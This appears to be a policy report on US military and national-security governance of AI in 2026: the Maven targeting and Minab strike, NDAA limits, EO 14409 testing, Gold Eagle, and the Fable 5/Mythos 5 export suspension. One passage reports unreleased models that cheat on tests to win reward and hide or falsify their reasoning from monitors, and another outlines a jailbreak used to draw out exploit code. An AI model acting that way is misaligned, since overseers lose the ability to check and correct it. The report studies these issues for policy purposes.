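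The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven, and Claude reportedly helped. The head of US Central Command confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools". The firmest evidence about a particular model is a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave in June for a court case against xAI. The officer stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. "Contributed" could cover anything from summarising reports to ranking targets, so the declaration shows that Grok was used but not how much the work depended on it.

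The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli attacks over 40 days, a pace it called nearly unprecedented in modern conflict. Just Security cautions that it is not certain that AI made this pace possible. There is little public evidence on the accuracy of AI targeting, and it is old. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

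### The strike on the Minab school

In the first days of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American forces were using Maven in the campaign at the time, but there is no official finding that AI caused the strike.

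Press reports go further, saying that the military listed the school as a military facility because its data was out of date, and that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Newsweek, citing US officials, also listed over-reliance on AI as a cause. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

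These accounts could both be true. An outdated building record could lead to the same error whether a person or a computer used it, so Palantir could be right that its software worked as designed. But staff who approve a thousand targets in a day have less time to notice that one of them is now a school. To separate the two explanations, investigators would need to know how the school got onto the target list and how long anyone spent checking it. Amodei's answer suggests that a model's developer may not have that information, even when asked about its own product.

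### The argument for adopting AI quickly

The administration argues from three premises. The first is that rivals will adopt military AI whatever the United States does, and NSPM-11 says they are doing so with little regard for human oversight. The second is that delay leads to more deaths, because AI can protect troops and make strikes more precise. The third is that the military can adopt AI quickly and safely because commanders remain responsible for what their systems do. If all three hold, waiting for outside rules is dangerous and has little benefit.

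Critics mostly accept the first premise. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy would be outdated within about six months and had to take account of adversaries' new capabilities. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government explained how anyone would check compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed that the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. American planners therefore have little reason to count on Chinese restraint. A race is a reason to adopt AI, but how much testing to do first is a separate question. Nguyen, the former NSA official, rejects the choice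 between halting AI and rushing it in with few safeguards. He reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards.

The second premise is plausible for some uses. Software that spots an incoming attack sooner may save soldiers, and better images may help a commander avoid civilians. But faster targeting means more strikes, each with some risk of a mistake. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, argues that taking people out of these decisions makes killing easier and so war more likely. Even the head of US Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, said that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal force, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A fair test would compare the error rates of AI systems and trained people doing the same job.

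Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Horowitz agrees that humans must stay accountable and thinks people in both parties have long held this view. He has doubts about enforcement because a chain of command restrains nobody if those at the top ignore the checks on them, and he questions whether this White House respects those checks. Nguyen's concern is more technical. A commander can vouch for a system only if someone can verify it, so he wants independent evaluation. He also wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law.

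The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the detailed framework that came with Biden's memorandum. That framework prohibited some uses, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing risk. The governance rules due in September could fill part of this gap. EPIC also complains that NSPM-11 protects the privacy of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. That wording is narrow, but the same passage refers to the Constitution's protections without limiting them to citizens, so an agency would have a weak case if it used the memorandum to deny noncitizens those rights.

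Commanders may also be held responsible for choices they did not really make. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. Operators also tend to trust a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Legal responsibility remains after a bad strike, but it makes people careful beforehand only if they expect someone to investigate and act on the result. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still published no findings.

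The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* in October. McManus urges Congress to use the 2027 defence bill to make sure the Pentagon upholds safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI.

### Limits in the 2027 defence bill

Congress sets defence policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that a law is necessary because the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time without a vote. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, had already proposed a bill in March that would ban autonomous killing without human authorisation, AI spying on Americans and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons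 (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). In the House, Don Beyer and Tom Barrett introduced a bipartisan bill on human oversight in July (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft of the NDAA in June. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House version requires less and leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon.

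| Subject | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | Commanders must be able to supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force | The Pentagon must update Directive 3000.09 with rules on human responsibility and intervention |
| AI that advises on targets | New framework covers military AI used in targeting | Updated directive must cover AI that recommends or influences decisions on force |
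| Testing | Trials in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt | Updated directive must set testing requirements |
| Failures | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

The Senate text also contains Slotkin's three prohibitions. Her bill would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances, if the system made no more errors than a human operator. The committee left out that waiver and a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

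The Senate rules would make a strike like the one on Minab easier to investigate, because systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target, but they would do less to prevent one. Just Security notes that the Senate proposals the committee drew on focus on the final decision to attack and mostly leave out the earlier work of building a target list. None of the proposals addresses the pace of AI-enabled operations. The testing rules also depend on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

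Some critics doubt that any such law would bind the department. One expert told Small Wars Journal that without ways to hold people to account, the bill might preserve only "the appearance of human control". Others asked in Responsible Statecraft what penalty anyone would face for breaking the rules. Horowitz, who is more hopeful, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new Directive 3000.09, because the military wants weapons that work. He said Congress could still make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

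The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate has not debated its own bill, because a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July. In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the limits would probably return in the next bill. Trump would have to sign that bill, or Congress override his veto, for it to become law.

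## Government testing of models before release

Testing lets a government find out what a model can do, and licensing also lets it forbid the model's release. For example, if testers found that a new model could break into a bank's network, officials without licensing powers could warn the bank and ask the developer to wait, but the developer could still release the model. Under a licensing system, the release would be illegal until officials approved it.

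The United States has two voluntary schemes for testing frontier models and no licensing system. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, runs one, and the NSA has the leading role in the other under EO 14409.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

Anthropic and OpenAI made their agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. CAISI can assess these companies' models before release and again afterwards. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

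When a developer supplies a version with reduced safeguards, testing it shows roughly what a thief could do with the weights, or what a user could do after defeating the safeguards. It shows little about how the product on sale behaves, so testers also need the ordinary version to check whether the safeguards work.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from across the government. They give CAISI regular feedback, which lets the standards laboratory draw on people who can recognize a dangerous result in their own field.

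CAISI can do little about a bad result except report it. NIST describes the agreements as encouraging "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to fix a problem.

### How 90 days became 30

The administration considered a stricter policy in spring 2026. An early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have made testing mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the draft made testing voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Gold and Holmes reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days.

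Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. He called off the ceremony that day, while executives he had invited were still travelling to Washington, according to Fortune (2026). He said the order "could've been a blocker" in the race with China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had spoken to him beforehand, according to The Washington Times (2026). OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

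On 2 June Trump signed a version of the order that Tech Policy Press called nearly identical to the earlier one, except that it gave the government up to 30 days instead of 90. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), described the change as a victory for the AI industry. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies had worried that 90 days would delay their products and might stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests.

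There is also a security argument for the shorter period. In both versions the government gets the model before the trusted partners do, so a longer review delays access for defenders as well as customers. Haigh of the NCSC cited an estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier in hacking. On that estimate, a 90-day review would use up at least half of the lead before any hospital or bank could use the new model to look for its own weaknesses.

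Thirty days gives testers plenty of time to run existing tests, but is probably too short to build a new one for an ability that nobody expected. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy network, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through it took less than a day.

### What EO 14409 sets up

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing process. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to develop a classified benchmark to measure a model's advanced cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model "covered". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that standard. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

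The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see its result. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is above the threshold. It also expects foreign developers to hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency, because their governments might object.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe this instead as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the planned release to trusted partners and general sale, so those partners could have the model to themselves for a few hours or for months.

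The developer and the government choose the partners together, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them. The purpose is to protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. However, a small hospital may not have anyone who can use such a model safely.

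The order bans reading its frontier-model section as a licensing power, but the ban covers only what that section authorises. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so officials can still restrict a model under another law. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that believed the NSA had misused its access to a model would need some other legal ground to sue, such as a contract.

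### Gold Eagle

Under the order, the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. It promised that Gold Eagle would receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before".

AI has made such a clearinghouse more useful. If ten companies scan the same free software with similar models, its maintainer may receive ten reports of one flaw, along with some reports of flaws that do not exist. Gold Eagle is meant to check the reports and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). It then passes suitable reports to VINCE, a platform where the person who found a flaw can work with the software's maker to fix it. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built VINCE and has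 run it since 2020.

Gold Eagle can reduce the backlog of vulnerability reports, but fixes may take just as long because the software's maker still has to write them and users have to install them. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

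Companies also have legal reasons to be cautious about reporting flaws. At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would keep reports confidential, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The main legal protections for companies that share such information came from a 2015 law and were authorised only until 30 September 2026, so later reports would be protected only if Congress extended those protections. A list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to any intelligence service. The Treasury had to consult the NSA when it set up the clearinghouse, and the order does not state whether the NSA may use reported flaws in its own operations.

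### The unpublished framework

The detailed terms for testing are in a separate document, the "voluntary framework". An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies on 4 August.

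The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

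Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people briefed at the August meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites them as saying that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several agencies would take part.

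Officials also urged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers then see a nearly finished product, whereas an early version might gain or lose abilities in later training. But a problem found in the final month is harder to fix without delaying the launch.

The framework seems likely to cover very few companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit anything. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. This matters to Britain, where AISI tests American models.

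### An imaginary model in 2027

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model called Heron, which it hopes to sell from April 2027. If everyone cooperates, the process could run like this:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | The company asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | The company |
| 22 January | Heron is above the classified threshold, so it becomes a covered model | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
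| 1 February | Government testers get access | The company |
| 15 February | A bank, a grid operator and a maker of operating systems become trusted partners | The company and the government |
| 3 March | The partners receive Heron and begin to scan their systems | The company |
| 10 March | The bank finds a flaw in a widely used program and reports it to Gold Eagle | The bank |
| 7 April | Heron goes on general sale | The company |

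Of these periods, the order sets only the 30 days from 1 February to 3 March. It sets no time limit for the NSA director's decision, which takes 18 days here, and the company chose the five-week gap between partners' access and general sale.

Suppose the testers find on 20 February that Heron can take over the controls of a water utility. They can tell the company and ask it to wait two months, but EO 14409 gives them no way to stop the sale. The company may agree to wait, add safeguards and keep to its schedule, or ignore the testers.

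The partners' head start can also be too short even when there is no disagreement. If the maker of the flawed program needs six weeks to repair it, the repair will be ready on 21 April, two weeks after Heron goes on sale to the public. During those two weeks, every organisation that uses the program would depend on the public version's safeguards for protection.

### Open-weight models

If the company planned to publish Heron's weights instead of selling access, it could skip the government review. This exclusion comes from the August framework, which also disclaims any restriction on open models after release. EO 14409 does not mention open-weight models. The exclusion can seem backwards, because nobody can withdraw published weights, so testing before release ought to matter more for open models.

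Many of the best open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist defending the administration, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary American test was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

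Another argument for excluding open models from testing is that they lag behind closed ones. If open models reach an ability some months after closed models do, tests on closed models already show the government which abilities open models will soon have. This argument holds only while the delay lasts and if someone uses the warning to repair software. It also doesn't cover an ability that appears first in an open model.

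Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could help Chinese companies. The effect is probably small, because Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for the tests. They would gain mainly from any delay to their American competitors' closed models, and that delay is at most 30 days per model unless the company agrees to more.

None of this is a reason to exempt American open-weight developers, who could take part as easily as OpenAI. They could give the government and a few trusted defenders their weights some weeks before publishing them. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

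### Developers that decline

Heron's developer would break no rule by never contacting the government, but a large developer may find it hard to refuse a review. Ramkumar reported that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. OpenAI had already delayed its newest tools while the administration finished the framework, although no published rule required it to. A source told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

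Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could turn a voluntary test into a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects from a reasonable company. If criminals used an untested Heron to steal from a bank, the bank's lawyers could point out that every major competitor had submitted its models for testing.

The government can also press companies outside testing. It is a major customer, and in June 2026 it made Anthropic suspend access to a model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use their role in early access against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware noted that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

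Some companies are therefore much freer than others to refuse "voluntary" testing. A start-up with no federal contracts risks little by refusing, but officials are also less likely to ask it. For the three or four companies whose models officials most want to test, the pressure may come close to a licensing requirement, without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

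Companies outside the framework complain that they cannot judge its terms, which the White House shows only to participants. Critics worry that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI (Nolan, 2026).

### Models kept for internal use

The company might also use Heron only for its own research and not sell it. The government counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners. If the company plans no release, the 30 days have no start date, and the request to submit models shortly before release doesn't apply.

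This case became much more realistic in autumn 2026. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

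The sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at cheating to get it. Developers used to catch this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The most advanced models reportedly hide some of that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

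Mills relies on anonymous sources and gives no test results for the unreleased models. There is better evidence that the models are very capable, because a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

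Mills also attributes the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to unreleased models. If that is right, a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, and a review tied to release would come too late.

The government has voluntary ways to examine internal models. CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models, and EO 14409 lets a developer ask about any model under development, whether or not it has a release date. But nothing in the order prompts developers to ask. The benchmark also measures cyber ability, while the employees worry mainly about control, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but still able to deceive the people who supervise it.

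Some people in the industry want companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products built with them. The order does not define "release", so it is unclear whether a service that uses Heron to find software flaws, without giving customers direct access to it, would count as one. The government could avoid this problem by tying the review to the start of wide internal use, but it would then depend on companies to report that use.

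### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model goes on sale without the extra review. If it is too low, the government asks for access to ordinary products and may delay them.

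The objection slightly overstates the director's formal role. EO 14409 gives the Treasury and CISA a share in building the benchmark, and the director has to consult other officials before deciding. But those officials all belong to the same administration, and the NSA, which also wants to use the models it judges, knows far more about hacking than most of them.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, making its score nearly meaningless. A realistic hacking test may also depend on unpatched flaws, which publication would reveal to attackers. Publishing even the threshold might show a foreign intelligence service which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous.

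These reasons do not apply to everything the White House has withheld. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the tests, so it would not help anyone cheat. Most of the framework's terms, such as how long the government may keep a model and who is liable if it leaks, could also be published without revealing anything about the tests.

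The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors for the benchmark from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessment. The Federation accepts that this would take extra time, which matters when the whole review lasts 30 days. The assessors could check the benchmark between reviews instead of repeating every test.

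The centres' independence from the government is less certain. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, funds several of the centres the Federation names. One of these is the Software Engineering Institute, which also runs the platform that receives reports from Gold Eagle. Pentagon-funded centres could probably spot a badly designed test, but they might be slower to report that the NSA had set the threshold to suit its own needs.

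## Government limits on who may use a released model

Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to license frontier models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a licence for two of its models. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model only to vetted customers at first, and OpenAI agreed.

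Both steps were new. In National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the first step as the earliest known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

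### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers detected and blocked hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

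Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

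Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was minor and also worked on other companies' models. They may have taken this as a refusal, which could explain some of the difference between the accounts.

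Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carried its report. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to any country or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including foreign citizens on its own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

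The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

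Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he had also reserved the right, in his letter of 26 June, to change the licence requirements again. The promise about future models gives the Commerce Department a say in Anthropic's launches long after the dispute over one jailbreak has ended.

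### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, so the government's case comes mostly from Sacks and unnamed officials. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Officials also feared that China would get access to the model and might copy it by distillation, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

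The jailbreak was probably the trigger but only part of the cause. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off that company's access soon after the government asked. The company named in press accounts says the suspicion has no basis.

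If officials believed that foreign hackers could now use Mythos's abilities, they had reason to hurry, because each extra day of debate would have given attackers another day to use them. Writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless argues that a fast, sweeping suspension is the conservative choice because it stops the export first and leaves the technical argument for later.

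There is also a reason to keep the details of a working jailbreak from the public, since attackers could use them. That reason doesn't justify withholding them from the developer, which has to repair the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that it had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

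### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that had already been released.

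Anthropic had a stake in this result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security and saw the Amazon report, took a similar view. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She said the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that models need to answer such questions for defenders to keep up. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and found them extraordinarily strong.

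Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, which makes the model slightly safer. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine programming, so the model is slightly less useful to people who repair software.

This evidence suggests the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It is weaker evidence on whether Fable 5 should have been on sale at all. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities, and doubts that any developer can prevent this. Officials could reasonably have decided that this risk was too high for a model as strong as Mythos. In that case they needed to object before 9 June, and fixing one narrow jailbreak would not have addressed their concern.

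Neither side had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or learn it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score close to zero on the first.

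### Export law and hosted models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for civilian technology that foreign militaries or spies could use. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through regulations, which it normally changes by publishing a rule. In urgent cases, it can instead send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for a particular item. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

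Lutnick's "is informed" letter of 12 June cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both. The first covers military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to almost every foreigner and named no military intelligence use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had first gone through the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for such controls, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

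A more basic difficulty is that Fable 5 stayed on Anthropic's servers. A customer in Paris sends a question to those servers and gets an answer back. The regulations do cover some transfers that cross no border. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the technology itself has to be released, and Fable 5's users never see its weights or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

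Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because a rival can copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. A Harvard Law Review piece counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers a release.

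Rozenshtein considers the other argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This fits a working exploit quite well, but not a translated email or a recipe, which Lutnick's order also stopped foreigners from getting. To defend such a broad ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

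Lawyers disagree about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the House would hardly have needed to pass the bill if existing law already covered remote use.

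In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of advanced closed models to the export control list. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled innovation. Even that rule, which was written for AI models, would have fit Fable 5 poorly, because ordinary customers never receive the weights. It would have mattered most for foreign engineers at Anthropic, including some the company would need to fix a jailbreak.

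A court may never settle the question for this order. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Lutnick discussed the request with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

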